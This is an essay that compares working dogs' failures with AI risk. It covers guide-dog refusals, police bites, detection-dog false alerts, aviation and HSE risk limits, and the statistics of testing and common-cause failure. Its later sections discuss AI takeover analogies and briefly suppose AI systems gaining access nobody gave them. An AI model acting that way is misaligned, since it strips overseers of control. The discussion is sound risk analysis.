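At a road, a guide dog's owner decides when to cross and tells the dog to go. In advanced training, dogs learn to disobey that command if a vehicle is coming, a skill known as intelligent disobedience. In practice sessions, one instructor drives along the road while the owner tells the dog to cross, and another stays close behind the pair. The dog learns a specific exception to a command it otherwise follows, rather than to ignore its owner whenever it sees fit.

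A guide dog can make a mistake at a road by crossing in front of a car or by refusing to cross when the road is empty. The first error is far more dangerous, but after enough false refusals, an owner who can't see the road may start urging the dog on without knowing whether it has stopped for a car or an interesting smell.

The dog acts as a backup, so it can make crossing much safer without being perfect. Suppose an owner gives the command to cross at a dangerous moment once in 500 crossings, and the dog fails to refuse one in 50 of those commands. If the two errors are unrelated, the pair steps in front of a car once in 25,000 crossings, or about once in seven years at ten crossings a day. Testing a dog to that standard is hard, because a dog that missed one car in 50 would still have a two-in-three chance of getting through 20 test crossings without a mistake.

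Little is known about how often working guide dogs make such errors. Craigon, Hobson-West and colleagues (2017) interviewed 63 British owners for *She's a dog at the end of the day*. The owners valued safe behavior around traffic most and complained most about pulling. In the New Zealand partnerships, handlers praised how the dog performed specific guiding tasks in 71% of cases and criticized it in 30%, sometimes both for the same dog. One dog, for example, did not always stop where the pavement ended. Handlers also complained in 28% of cases that the dog was distracted at work.

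These figures count dogs with a fault that their handlers noticed, not mistakes per crossing. Handlers may never learn of a near miss if the driver brakes in time. Instructors also see few crossings, because after roughly the first year they routinely visit only every other year until the dog is eight. Cameras on the harnesses of a sample of working dogs could measure how often the dogs make mistakes at crossings.

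## Police and detection dogs: selection, bites and false alerts

Police patrol dogs track people and may bite and hold them, while detection dogs search by smell for drugs, explosives or other substances. American law enforcement agencies use about 15,000 dogs, according to The Marshall Project's *When Police Violence Is a Dog Bite* (2020), but no national database records the dogs or the people they bite.

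### Choosing dogs with drive

Police look for dogs with "drive", a persistent urge to chase, search and grab, whereas guide-dog schools withdraw dogs that are easily distracted by moving things. The Marshall Project's *The City Where Someone Was Bitten by a Police Dog* (2020) reports that the Indianapolis police pay about $10,000 for a dog and want it above all to hunt, but also to have "prey drive", the desire to chase and bite something that runs away. Kenneth Licklider, who sells dogs to the department, says trainers have to awaken this urge toward people, because "the dog lost his desire to bite a man eons ago." If so, training a patrol dog means working against one of the main effects of domestication.

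Detection dogs need drive too, because most of what they search contains nothing they are trained to find. *Working Dogs*, a journal editorial, describes the ideal as an unflagging desire to work for a toy or food. That desire can be a nuisance in a home. *Enhancing the Selection and Performance of Working Dogs* notes that dogs bred for protection work are often so motivated, reactive and energetic that they make difficult pets. A dog that fails police training may therefore be harder to rehome than one that fails guide-dog training.

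By one estimate, only about 30% of dogs that train for drug detection go on to do it. Programs that recruit from shelters may screen hundreds of dogs to find suitable ones, though this number includes dogs rejected before training. *Development of a modified C-BARQ for evaluating behavior in working dogs* attributes much of the shortage of detection dogs to high standards.

Predicting which dogs will succeed is as hard here as in guide work. *Genome scanning of behavioral selection in a canine olfactory detection breeding cohort* describes a study that gave 25 cognitive tests to retrievers training for assistance or detection. Different tests predicted success in the two jobs, so a poor assistance dog might still make a good detection dog. *A Systematic Review of the Reliability and Validity of Behavioural Tests* found only one report in which aggression toward people predicted how well police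 dogs worked. In another report, puppies that reacted to noise with less fear and more curiosity at seven weeks were less likely to pass police certification later. Most trainers would expect the reverse, and the result could be chance.

Supervisors also have to act on warnings about unsuitable dogs. The Seattle Office of Inspector General's *Audit of SPD Patrol Canine Teams* (2020) found that two dogs that often turned away from suspects had stayed on patrol for about 16 and 9 months. Outside trainers had warned supervisors about both dogs, and one had failed its first certification attempt. According to one of the trainers, a lieutenant replied that the handler had bonded with the dog and that it would be good for demonstrations. The trainer thought a dog that lacked confidence was more likely to bite by accident, so keeping a timid dog doesn't necessarily reduce the risk of bites.

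### Bites that follow orders or training

A bite that a handler orders is not a failure of obedience, even if the order is excessive or unlawful. A dog may also bite without a specific order because it was trained to. Seattle trains its patrol dogs to bite suspects they find unless the handler tells them not to. A dog that meets a suspect around a blind corner may bite before the handler can speak. The city therefore requires handlers to assume that every deployment could end in a bite. Some other departments teach dogs to circle the suspect and bark instead.

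Bite rates for police dogs mostly reflect how police use the dogs. Indianapolis police dogs bit 243 people in 2017–2019, while those in Chicago, Philadelphia and San Francisco bit one person in each city. Indianapolis had 23 patrol dogs, so each bit an average of about 3.5 people a year, roughly 50 times the rate for American pet dogs. The city let officers send dogs after people who fled over minor offenses, and at least 65% of the people bitten were unarmed and had not acted violently.

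Departments often defend their dogs with the "bite ratio", the share of dog-assisted arrests that end in a bite. *A One Health Approach to Public Safety*, a review of American police dogs, gives published ratios of 14% to 44%. The Indianapolis ratio was 12% to 16%, below a federal guideline of 20%, yet the city had the most bites per resident of the 20 largest US cities. A department can lower its ratio by taking dogs to more arrests that would have ended peacefully anyway. In Seattle, auditors found the ratio unreliable because of how the canine unit counted arrests.

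Police-dog bites sent about 3,600 people a year to emergency departments nationally in 2005–2013, according to Giving Compass. Criminal Legal News' *Data Expose Demographics Police Dog Bites* traces the figure to a forensic medicine journal, which published Loder and Meixner's *The demographics of dog bites due to K-9 (legal intervention)* (2019). These visits made up about 1% of all emergency visits for dog bites. There was about one a year for every four police dogs, compared with one for every 170 to 250 pet dogs. Police may take people they arrest to hospital for wounds that others would treat at home, which would exaggerate the difference. The estimate doesn't separate bites that handlers ordered from accidents.

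### The wrong person, or a dog that won't let go

The Marshall Project's *She Went Out For A Walk. Then Drogo The Police Dog Charged* (2020) reports that since 2011, police dogs had bitten at least 40 people whom police were not pursuing. Reporters could count only the cases they could document, so this total, about 0.1% of the emergency visits over the same period, isn't a usable rate.

One of the 40 was Ayanna Brooks, who was walking her own dog in Washington, D.C., in 2018 when a police car stopped nearby. A patrol dog named Drogo got out without a leash, ignored an order to get down and bit Brooks's leg. She needed 21 stitches. Drogo had trained for four months, won an award for skills that included obedience, and worked for a year without known problems. His handler, who had let him escape, said that another officer's orders had distracted her and that Drogo probably stopped hearing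 her amid the lights and sirens.

Official records can easily miss accidental bites. Seattle counted 33 bites as uses of force between January 2014 and June 2019, but it doesn't classify accidental bites as force, and its Force Review Board doesn't review them. In Western Australia, the Corruption and Crime Commission (2022) found 317 reports of force involving police dogs over five years. Nearly 200 were from the final year, after police began to include cases in which the dog challenged someone without touching them. Police dogs also bite officers by accident. Police Magazine reports that most such bites in Prince George's County, Maryland, happened on patrol rather than in training.

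Police dogs can also fail to let go when ordered. In *Maulings by California police dogs linked to lack of regulation* (Los Angeles Times, 2024), Altaf Saadi, a neurologist who helped write a report on these injuries, said that dogs often fail to release on command. Officers then pull them off, which can tear the wound. In Montgomery, Alabama, a handler took almost two minutes to remove a dog from Joseph Pettaway, who bled to death. An Indianapolis handler wrote that "the bite itself is the reward", which may help explain why some dogs don't let go.

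A long bite doesn't prove disobedience, because the handler may have waited before telling the dog to stop. Departments could measure failures to release by timing the gap between the command and the release on body-camera footage.

### What an alert is worth

Three figures describe the accuracy of a detection dog:

- The hit rate is the share of searches with the target present in which the dog alerts to it.
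- The false-alert rate is the share of searches without the target in which the dog alerts anyway.
- The predictive value is the share of all alerts that are correct.

As with shelter tests for aggression, most alerts can be wrong when the target is rare, even if the dog is accurate. Suppose a dog has a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alert rate, and sniffs 10,000 people, of whom 100 carry drugs. It alerts to 90 of the 100 carriers and to 495 of the other 9,900 people. Only 90 of its 585 alerts, about 15%, are correct. The same dog does much better in a crowd with more carriers:

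| Share of people carrying drugs | Correct alerts per 10,000 people | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |

Even in the first row, an alert raises the chance that someone is carrying drugs from 1% to 15%. That may be a good reason to question them, but it is a much weaker reason to strip-search them.

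### Test results and street results

Researchers in Poland ran 1,219 test searches with 164 police-trained dogs. The dogs correctly indicated the hidden drug in 87.7% of searches, gave a false alert in 5.3%, and failed to find the drug within ten minutes in 7.0%. These percentages add up to 100%, so every search apparently had a drug to find, and the 5.3% doesn't measure how often dogs alert in places without drugs. Accuracy fell to about 64% when dogs searched the outside of cars and 58% when they searched the inside.

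*Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior* (DeChant, Ford and Hall, 2020) tested 20 professional teams trained on drugs, explosives, bed bugs or fire accelerants, and included a room with no target. The teams found the target in 50% of searches in one room and 65% in another, and 40% of the teams gave a false alert in the empty room. With only 20 teams, the true false-alert rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. A room has more places where a dog can alert by mistake than one person does, so this rate doesn't apply directly to a dog sniffing a crowd.

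New South Wales, Australia, has some of the most detailed field data. The table combines the NSW Police Force's *Statistics for searches, detections and admissions following drug dog indications* (2019), Redfern Legal Centre's *The Use of Strip Searches & Drug Dogs in NSW* (2025) and a government answer in NSW Parliament's *Police Drug Enforcement* (2026).

| Searches after a dog's alert | Number | Drugs found |
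|---|---|---|
| All personal searches, 2011–12 to 2018–19 | 100,047 | 33% |
| Strip searches, 2014–2023 | 6,716 | 40% |
| Strip searches, 2024 | 355 | 61% |
| Strip searches, 2025 | 213 | 62% |

Police carried out far fewer of these strip searches in 2024 than before, so the higher success rate may reflect more selective searching rather than better dogs. InDaily's *‘Obscene’ number of festival body searches due to drug-sniffing dog fail* (2023) gives a lower success rate of 25% for all searches from 2013 to mid-2023. That implies about 23,000 finds in ten years, but the police table has over 24,000 in six of those years, so the two sources must define searches or finds differently.

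In Redfern Legal Centre's data, strip searches found drugs 40% of the time after a dog's alert, but only 11% of the time without one. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since some of the searches without an alert may have been for weapons or stolen goods, but it suggests that the alerts carry some information. The Centre, which wants police to stop using drug dogs at festivals, nevertheless calls the dogs statistically inaccurate. The alerts are less useful for catching dealers. The state Ombudsman's *Review of the Police Powers Drug Detection Dogs* (2006) found the dogs ineffective for that purpose, and the 213 strip searches in 2025 led to only 19 charges of supplying drugs.

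Field data also can't show how accurate the dogs are, because nobody searches the people the dogs ignore. If about one person in 38 carried drugs, a dog with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alert rate would be right in a third of its alerts. A much worse dog, with rates of 60% and 40%, would be right just as often if one person in four carried drugs. The success rate also partly reflects officers' judgment, because under police procedure an alert alone isn't sufficient grounds for a search and officers should question people first.

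### The residual-odor defense

When a dog alerts but no drugs are found, handlers often attribute the alert to residual odor, the smell that a drug leaves behind. This is plausible, since drug odor could persist at a site for at least 48 hours in the Polish tests, and a jacket worn around cannabis smokers might well smell of cannabis the next day. In such cases the dog correctly detects the odor even though the person searched has no drugs.

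The New South Wales police make a similar argument. InDaily quotes a spokeswoman as saying that most searches find either drugs or someone who admits recent contact with them. In the police table, 55% of the people searched had no drugs but admitted recent use or possession, which leaves 12% with neither. But an admission doesn't show that the dog smelled anything. Many people whom the dogs ignored at a music festival might admit the same thing if police asked them.

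Officials can also cite residual odor to excuse almost any false alert. *Cueing and Probable Cause* (Ensminger and Papet, 2011) describes an Arizona case in which they used it to explain why a dog alerted on nearly every vehicle it sniffed. The trial judge replied that if nearly every vehicle did contain drugs or their odor, it was hard to see why police needed a dog.

### What the handler expects

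*Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* (Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer, 2011) describes the best-known experiment on handlers. Eighteen teams trained to find drugs, explosives or both each made eight short searches in a church. The researchers told handlers that in some searches, red paper marked the location of a target scent. They also hid sausages and tennis balls as decoys for the dogs, but no drugs or explosives, so every alert was wrong.

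Handlers reported 225 alerts. Only 21 of the 144 searches had none, according to AviationPros' *Inside Airport Security Blog*. When there was red paper, alerts clustered around it, and more occurred there than at the decoys. The red paper clearly changed the location of alerts, but their average number was the same with and without it. DeChant and colleagues' summary, that there were more false alerts when handlers believed a scent was present, therefore isn't quite right. Handlers had reason to expect scents in the unmarked searches too, so the experiment can't show how many of the 225 alerts were due to expectation.

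Ensminger and Papet point out that an experimenter had briefly carried bags of marijuana and gunpowder into each room, which could have left an odor, and that the dogs searched no room without this possible contamination. The researchers also made no videos, so nobody can check whether the dogs alerted or the handlers only thought they did. These are fair criticisms of the total of 225, but stray odor wouldn't explain why alerts clustered around the pieces of red paper. The handlers contributed to the error, whether they cued the dogs or misread them.

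DeChant and colleagues tested a milder expectation. They told half the handlers that one of three rooms was empty and told the others nothing. The uninformed handlers did not call more false alerts in the empty room. But the two groups reported similar expectations of finding a scent there, so the instructions may not have changed what handlers believed. The videos suggest that handlers can contribute to missed targets. When professional teams missed a target, the dog had sniffed the target's location about 9.5 seconds longer than it sniffed a comparable spot, so a more attentive handler might have searched there again.

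Lit told NPR that the study was "a real career-ender" because handlers felt tricked and refused to cooperate with further research. In the same report, a police handler in Washington State says dogs alert about 99% of the time when officers bring them out, because the officers already know what is in the car. If that figure is accurate, an alert provides almost no evidence beyond the officer's suspicion, even if that suspicion is usually correct.

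### What certification covers

A certificate shows that a particular dog and handler passed a particular test. In *You Are Not My Handler!*, nine detection dogs were each tested with their usual handler and with another one. The dogs found fewer targets with the other handler, and three did not work for that handler at all.

Tests may also be easier than the work dogs do in the field. *Canine Olfaction*, a review, cites a study in which 87% of dogs trained to detect potassium chlorate, an ingredient of some explosives, missed at least one of four explosive mixtures containing it. In *Initial trail selection in mantrailing dogs under double-blind field conditions*, dogs meant to follow one person's scent chose between trails no better than chance. Laboratory studies have shown that dogs can tell people apart by smell, so this result is evidence about the field task rather than about dogs'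 sense of smell.

Some tests check for the handler's influence. Fred Helfers, a retired police handler, designed one for an association in the Pacific Northwest. Neither the handler nor the examiner knows where the drugs are. Helfers rolls dice to choose the hiding places, and sometimes several searches in a row have no drugs to find. He told NPR that some new teams failed such a sequence because the handlers kept searching and may have seen an alert that wasn't there.

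American courts give certification considerable weight. In 2011, the Florida Supreme Court ruled that judges should also consider how often a dog had alerted in the field when there were no drugs. The US Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2013, holding that success in certification or training can be enough to trust an alert unless the defendant shows otherwise. The Court had good reason to prefer controlled tests, since field records don't show when a dog missed drugs. But a dog that tends to alert wherever its handler expects drugs can still pass if the test has no empty searches or the handler knows where the drugs are.

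## Setting an acceptable failure rate

Engineers and regulators usually set a tolerable failure rate by naming the worst outcome, estimating how many units will run and for how long, setting a limit on the total risk, and dividing that limit among the units. Then they ask whether anyone can show that a unit meets its share. Nobody did this for dogs, and people came to accept dogs' failure rates by living with the animals.

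### One failure in a billion flight hours

Civil aviation has the best-known limits. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) classes failures of aircraft systems by their worst effect. These are the limits in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024):

| Class | Worst effect on people aboard | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
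| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The last figure goes back to the British regulators who certified Concorde. They took the rate of severe accidents as one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave a limit of one per 10 million hours for all systems together. They then assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 possible catastrophic system failures and gave each an equal share of the limit, or one per billion hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from four accidents per million hours instead, which would make the limit a fourfold improvement on the existing rate. In both versions, the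 one-tenth share and the count of 100 failures are rough guesses.

Even a one-in-a-billion failure rate can create a considerable risk over many flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that a system that just meets this limit has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft has many such systems.

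Besides meeting the numerical limit, a manufacturer must show the FAA that no single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is. If experience shows that a catastrophic failure can happen, the FAA doesn't accept a calculation that puts it at one in a billion as sufficient proof of safety.

### The yearly risk to one person

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, starts from the person at risk. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) gives these guidelines for a person's yearly risk of death:

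| Yearly risk of death | HSE's general view |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 | Unacceptable for workers, with rare exceptions |
| Above 1 in 10,000 | Unacceptable for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them |
| Between those limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable, if it is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

A risk is "tolerable" here if society lives with it to secure some benefit and trusts somebody to control it, even if not everyone agrees to it. HSE considers an activity's benefits when the risk falls in the middle band, but above the upper limit it would normally rule the activity out whatever its benefits.

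HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people. It considers the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. The limit comes from a study of the industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risk ministers judged to be just tolerable after improvements. It reflects a political decision about one place, so HSE warns that it may not suit other kinds of risk. HSE also calls all these numbers guidelines, not rigid benchmarks. Industry uses them widely, in ways that Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues criticize in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*.

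A low average risk doesn't always satisfy the public. In the late 1990s, gas killed about one person in 1.5 million in Great Britain each year, which is within the broadly acceptable band. HSE still took firm action because some landlords were skipping safety checks and endangering their tenants. HSE's guidelines don't cover pets, but dogs are a similar case. They killed about 0.3 people per million in the UK in 2023, but the government still banned the XL Bully that year. The national average is a poor measure of the risk to a child who lives with a dangerous dog.

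### Why people accept dogs

At recent American rates, about one dog in a million kills someone each year. People accept this partly because they value dogs highly, and because many of those at risk chose to live with one. The harm is also limited, since an attack usually kills at most one person and the survivors can remove the dog and carry on.

Dogs also fail largely independently of one another. Dogs in the same pack may attack together, but an attack in one city doesn't set off dogs in another. Even if a popular sire passes on a dangerous trait, the trait takes years to spread through the population, so people have time to notice.

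When a dog injures someone, the victim can often claim compensation from the owner or the owner's insurer. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has drafted a model bill that would make developers of the most advanced AI strictly liable for harm, so victims wouldn't have to prove negligence. The bill would also void contracts that pass the cost to other parties. This could give developers a strong reason to prevent harms they can afford to pay for. But a company can't pay out more than it has, so liability gives it less reason to prevent a disaster whose damages would far exceed its assets.

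### From one unit to a billion

A rate that is safe for one unit may be unsafe for a large population. If N units each have a probability r of failing in a year, and they fail independently, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − r)^N

Here 1 − r is the chance that one unit has no failure during the year, and (1 − r)^N is the chance that all N units have none. When N × r is small, the chance of at least one failure is very close to N × r.

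| Units | Expected failures a year if r is 1 in a million | Chance of at least one | r needed to keep that chance below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | Almost 100% | 1 in 10 trillion |

Suppose a billion AI systems are running and one in a million fails each year, close to the rate at which dogs kill people. That would be about 1,000 failures a year. If each failure killed one person, as a fatal dog attack does, society might tolerate the deaths for a large enough benefit.

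If a single failure could kill everyone, only the chance of at least one failure matters. A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year would match HSE's upper limit for the public, because each person's risk of dying would equal the risk of the catastrophe. The failure rate per system would then have to be about 1 in 10 trillion a year, which is ten million times lower than the dog rate.

Even this limit is lenient, because it would allow about a 1% chance of catastrophe over a century. It is also only half the frequency that HSE tolerates for an accident killing 50 people. If HSE's limit tightened in proportion to the number of deaths, an accident killing a million people would have to be rarer than one in 100 million per year.

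The required rate is less extreme if one failure isn't enough to cause a catastrophe. If other safeguards contained all but one in a million failures, each system could fail at a rate of one in 10 million. But somebody would have to show that the safeguards are that good and don't tend to fail at the same time as the systems.

### What testing can show

Statisticians use the rule of three to interpret a test with no failures. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − r)^n, which falls to 5% when n × r is about 3. So after n trials with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. A system that passes 100 trials could still fail 3% of the time.

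To show a yearly rate below 10^-13, testers would need 30 trillion system-years without a failure. That would take 30,000 years even if they could watch all billion systems at once. A larger fleet would take just as long, because it would supply more system-years of testing but require a proportionately lower failure rate from each system. Ten years without a failure anywhere in the fleet would show only that the yearly chance of a failure somewhere in the fleet is below about 26%.

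Aircraft software has the same problem on a smaller scale. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, testers would wait more than a million years to see one copy fail, or 114 years to see the first failure among 10,000 copies.

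Fixing software bugs as they appear doesn't help enough, because the common ones appear first and the rest take longer and longer to find. Using data from six experimental programs, Butler and Finelli projected that finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini ask what an observer should believe after a program has run without failing. If the observer had no earlier opinion about its reliability, 1,000 hours without a failure gives only even odds of another 1,000, and even odds of a billion hours would require a billion hours of testing without a failure.

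Other evidence also has limits. If a development method has produced ten highly reliable products out of ten, the same reasoning gives only a 92% chance that the next one will be as reliable. A mathematical proof can be much stronger, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and doesn't cover anything important that the description leaves out.

Testing is more promising for a system that seldom faces a dangerous choice. Butler and Finelli calculate that if their system received only one input a month, and testers could run and check an input in a tenth of a second, the million-year wait would shrink to 16 days. They consider this unrealistic for the aircraft controls they had in mind, which process ten or more inputs a second. It could be more realistic for some AI systems. If each system faced one dangerous situation a year, and testers could simulate a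 million of them a second, they could run 30 trillion trials in about a year.

The simulations would have to include the situations that the systems later encounter in use, in the same proportions. This is hard to do because testers may not have thought of the situations that lead to a catastrophe.

### Failures with a common cause

Aircraft makers combine parts whose failure rates are high enough to measure, so they can certify a system without running it for billions of hours. Suppose an aircraft has two control channels, either of which can fly it alone, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

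But if 1% of the failures in one channel also disable the other, perhaps because the channels share a power supply, both will fail about once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often as if they failed independently. Engineers call these common-cause failures. The FAA therefore expects manufacturers to look for anything that could disable several systems at once, such as a design error, a maintenance mistake, a fire or a lightning strike.

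Extra copies of the same program don't protect against a bug, because every copy has it. Some engineers hoped to avoid this by having separate teams write versions of a program and using the answer that most versions gave. Butler and Finelli describe the best-known test of the idea, in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on about 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

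Separately written versions of a program tend to fail on the same inputs, partly because different programmers make similar mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini add that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. Using several versions still tends to be safer than using one, but multiplying their failure rates would underestimate the chance that they all fail together.

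Testing can't easily establish independence either. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million, again a thousand times as often as independence would predict. Testers who ran them for a century would probably never see a joint failure.

Identical copies of an AI model are likely to fail less independently than programs written by separate teams. In the extreme case, the same rare event triggers the same fault in every copy. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a year, a billion copies would have no failures in almost every year, but about once in a million years they would all fail together. The long-run average is still 1,000 failures a year, but a society that could easily cope with 1,000 separate failures might not survive a billion simultaneous ones.

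If one failure is catastrophic, the required rate is less strict when all copies share a fault and fail together. The chance of at least one failure then equals each copy's failure rate, r, so a limit of 1 in 10,000 allows each copy a rate of 1 in 10,000. But the test becomes less informative by the same amount. A year of running a billion copies counts as only one trial, and after one trial without a failure the true rate could still be as high as 95%. Testers would again need about 30,000 years to show that the rate is within the limit.

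Real AI systems probably fall between these extremes. Copies of a model that serve different people receive different requests, so a fault that ordinary requests can trigger will soon appear in one of them. But a fault that depends on a situation no copy has yet met will stay hidden, however many copies are running. A copy is also a poor choice for checking the model's work, because it may miss the same things.

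### Proposed limits for AI

AI developers seldom state how much risk they consider tolerable. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. A developer might promise to tighten security once a model can give real help to someone making a biological weapon. Such a threshold specifies when the developer will act, but not how much risk should remain afterwards.

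Many developers also assess marginal risk, the difference between a model's risk and some baseline, but their baselines differ. If the baseline is the previous model, total risk can grow unnoticed. Ten releases that each add 10% to the risk would multiply it by 2.6.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites a 2024 proposal by Koessler and colleagues to follow the same order as other industries. A developer or regulator would first set a limit on risk, then model how an AI system could lead to harm. They would use the model to identify which capabilities would push the risk over the limit and which safeguards would bring it back down. Supporters argue that setting the limit first makes it harder to justify a product's risk once the product is ready.

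*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one AI developer's framework 0% for how it set a tolerable level of risk. The assessors found no sign that the developer had asked the public or regulators what risk they would accept, or had justified any departure from other industries' norms. The framework scored 34% for turning its risk tolerance into usable thresholds and safeguards.

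More recent proposals focus on estimating the risk. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) recommend Bayesian networks, which break an outcome into linked events and give each a probability that depends on the others. In an invented example, there is a 10% chance that a criminal group tries a certain attack this year, a 20% chance that an AI model makes the group capable of it, and a 5% chance that the defenses then fail. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 1,000 chance of a successful attack. Critics can challenge each number separately, and analysts can update it as evidence arrives. The result is only as good as the weakest estimate, and it will be far too low if the analysts have left out another route to the same harm.

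### Arguments over numerical limits

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) suggests a way to try to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. The most basic complaint about setting an acceptable failure rate is that nobody can do this. A government or other outside agency would build several forecasting systems on top of leading AI models and give them access to every major developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each system would independently estimate the chance of specific disasters over the next one to twelve months if the work continued. High forecasts would trigger regulation, so officials wouldn't have to wait for a model to demonstrate a dangerous ability.

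This would give regulators much better information than they have now, but it wouldn't fully answer the complaint. Officials could check over time whether events forecast at 10% happen about 10% of the time, but they would need thousands of comparable forecasts to tell a 1 in 10,000 chance from a 1 in 1,000 chance. Forecasting systems built on similar models could also make the same errors, in which case their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seemed.

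Another worry is that a developer who needs a low risk estimate will find a way to produce one. Some supporters of strict limits share this worry. The LessWrong post *upper bounds on tolerable risk* collects probability limits from many fields, including a design target for American bridges of about one failure in 4,300 over a bridge's lifetime. Its author thinks many people are too comfortable with chances of human extinction far above the limits that protect individual lives, but doesn't want rules that encourage fake low probabilities.

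The aviation rules partly address this problem, because they don't let a calculated probability excuse a design in which one failure would be catastrophic. A similar rule for AI would forbid any deployment in which one system's failure could by itself cause a catastrophe. Inspectors could check some of this without estimating probabilities, for example by looking at which equipment and accounts a system controls. The rule would be harder to apply to a system that could gain access nobody gave it.

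A limit can be useful even if it is arbitrary, as critics can fairly say any particular limit is. The Concorde limit depended on rough guesses and the Canvey Island limit on a political judgment. A speed limit is arbitrary in the same sense, but drivers and police still benefit from knowing it in advance.

The hardest disagreement is about benefits. HSE points out that electricity kills roughly one person in a million each year but saves many more, and AI might do the same. If some other danger had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone each year, and an AI system could remove it while adding a 1 in 10,000 risk of its own, people would be safer with the system. The LessWrong post denies that humanity faces any looming threat that only superintelligence could avert. Even someone who disagrees would need good evidence that the system's own risk is as low as 1 in 10,000, and a few years without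 a disaster couldn't provide it.

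## Comparing dogs with highly capable AI systems

People who argue about AI risk have compared AI systems to golden retrievers, chimpanzees, tiger cubs and military dogs. Of these animals, only dogs have large numbers of recorded failures, and those records can be used to test some of the comparisons.

### Dogs as reassurance

The LessWrong essayist who called dogs "somewhat reassuring" was answering an argument from evolution. According to that argument, natural selection favored humans who left many descendants, but people use contraception, so training an AI system toward a goal may not make it pursue that goal. The essayist replies that AI training is more like selective breeding, because developers and breeders both choose which situations to set up and which behavior to reward. Breeding gave dogs lower levels of stress hormones than wolves, and many breeds "hardly ever attack humans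 unprompted". The essayist attributes most of the attacks that do happen to breeds that people selected for aggression.

The essayist expects training to work even better than breeding. Breeders have to wait for a useful variation to appear by chance, whereas gradient descent, the standard method of training AI models, adjusts all of a model's internal numbers a little after each batch of examples. A language model can also learn a concept such as human welfare, which a dog's genes can't represent.

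It is fair to say that dogs "hardly ever" bite if you count by the hour, but American dogs still bite one person for every 14 dog-years. Counting only "unprompted" bites would exclude most of those in the Columbus hospital's records, including some that followed petting or a hug. An AI developer could likewise report a very low failure rate by excusing every failure that followed some trigger. The claim about aggressive breeds fits deaths better than bites, since Chihuahuas bit almost as many children in Orange County as pit bulls did.

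The dog evidence can't show whether training will work better than breeding. Finer control should help developers remove bad behavior from the situations they train on. But many dogs bite in a situation they have never met before, such as a baby crawling toward the food bowl, and finer control over familiar situations may not prevent those bites. The essayist would probably accept this, since they also wrote that no analogy can replace studying how trained models behave.

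### Golden retrievers, chimpanzees and tigers

Some writers compare AI to a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee that is charming until it grows up and attacks its owner. One critic asks why they don't choose a golden retriever, and suspects that people pick whichever animal suits their conclusion. One reply is that the golden retriever is the more cherry-picked example, because people have domesticated very few species, and each took a long time. The critic answers that developers select AI models for good behavior, which nobody does when breeding chimpanzees, but would rather people dropped the analogies and argued about how AI systems work.

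Using golden retrievers as evidence about AI cherry-picks both the species and the breed. People cite dogs because their domestication succeeded, and golden retrievers tend to be less aggressive than other dogs. Anyone who uses breeding as evidence about AI should also count XL Bullies, and animals that people have tamed but never domesticated, such as Asian elephants. Even a success rate across all species would be weak evidence, because nobody has seriously tried to domesticate most of them.

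Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, compared humanity's position with AI to that of someone with a "really cute tiger cub", who should worry unless they can be very sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up. In the same interview, reported in CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, he put the chance that AI will eventually take control from humans at 10% to 20%.

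Hinton's tiger comparison assumes part of what it is meant to show. A cub's owner has good reason to worry because people know what adult tigers are like, but nobody has yet seen an AI system far more capable than people. Tigers also have not been selected to live with humans, while developers train AI models extensively to behave well. The dog evidence supports a narrower version of Hinton's warning. An American guide-dog school that tested puppies found that good early behavior is weak evidence about later behavior.

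### Users as handlers

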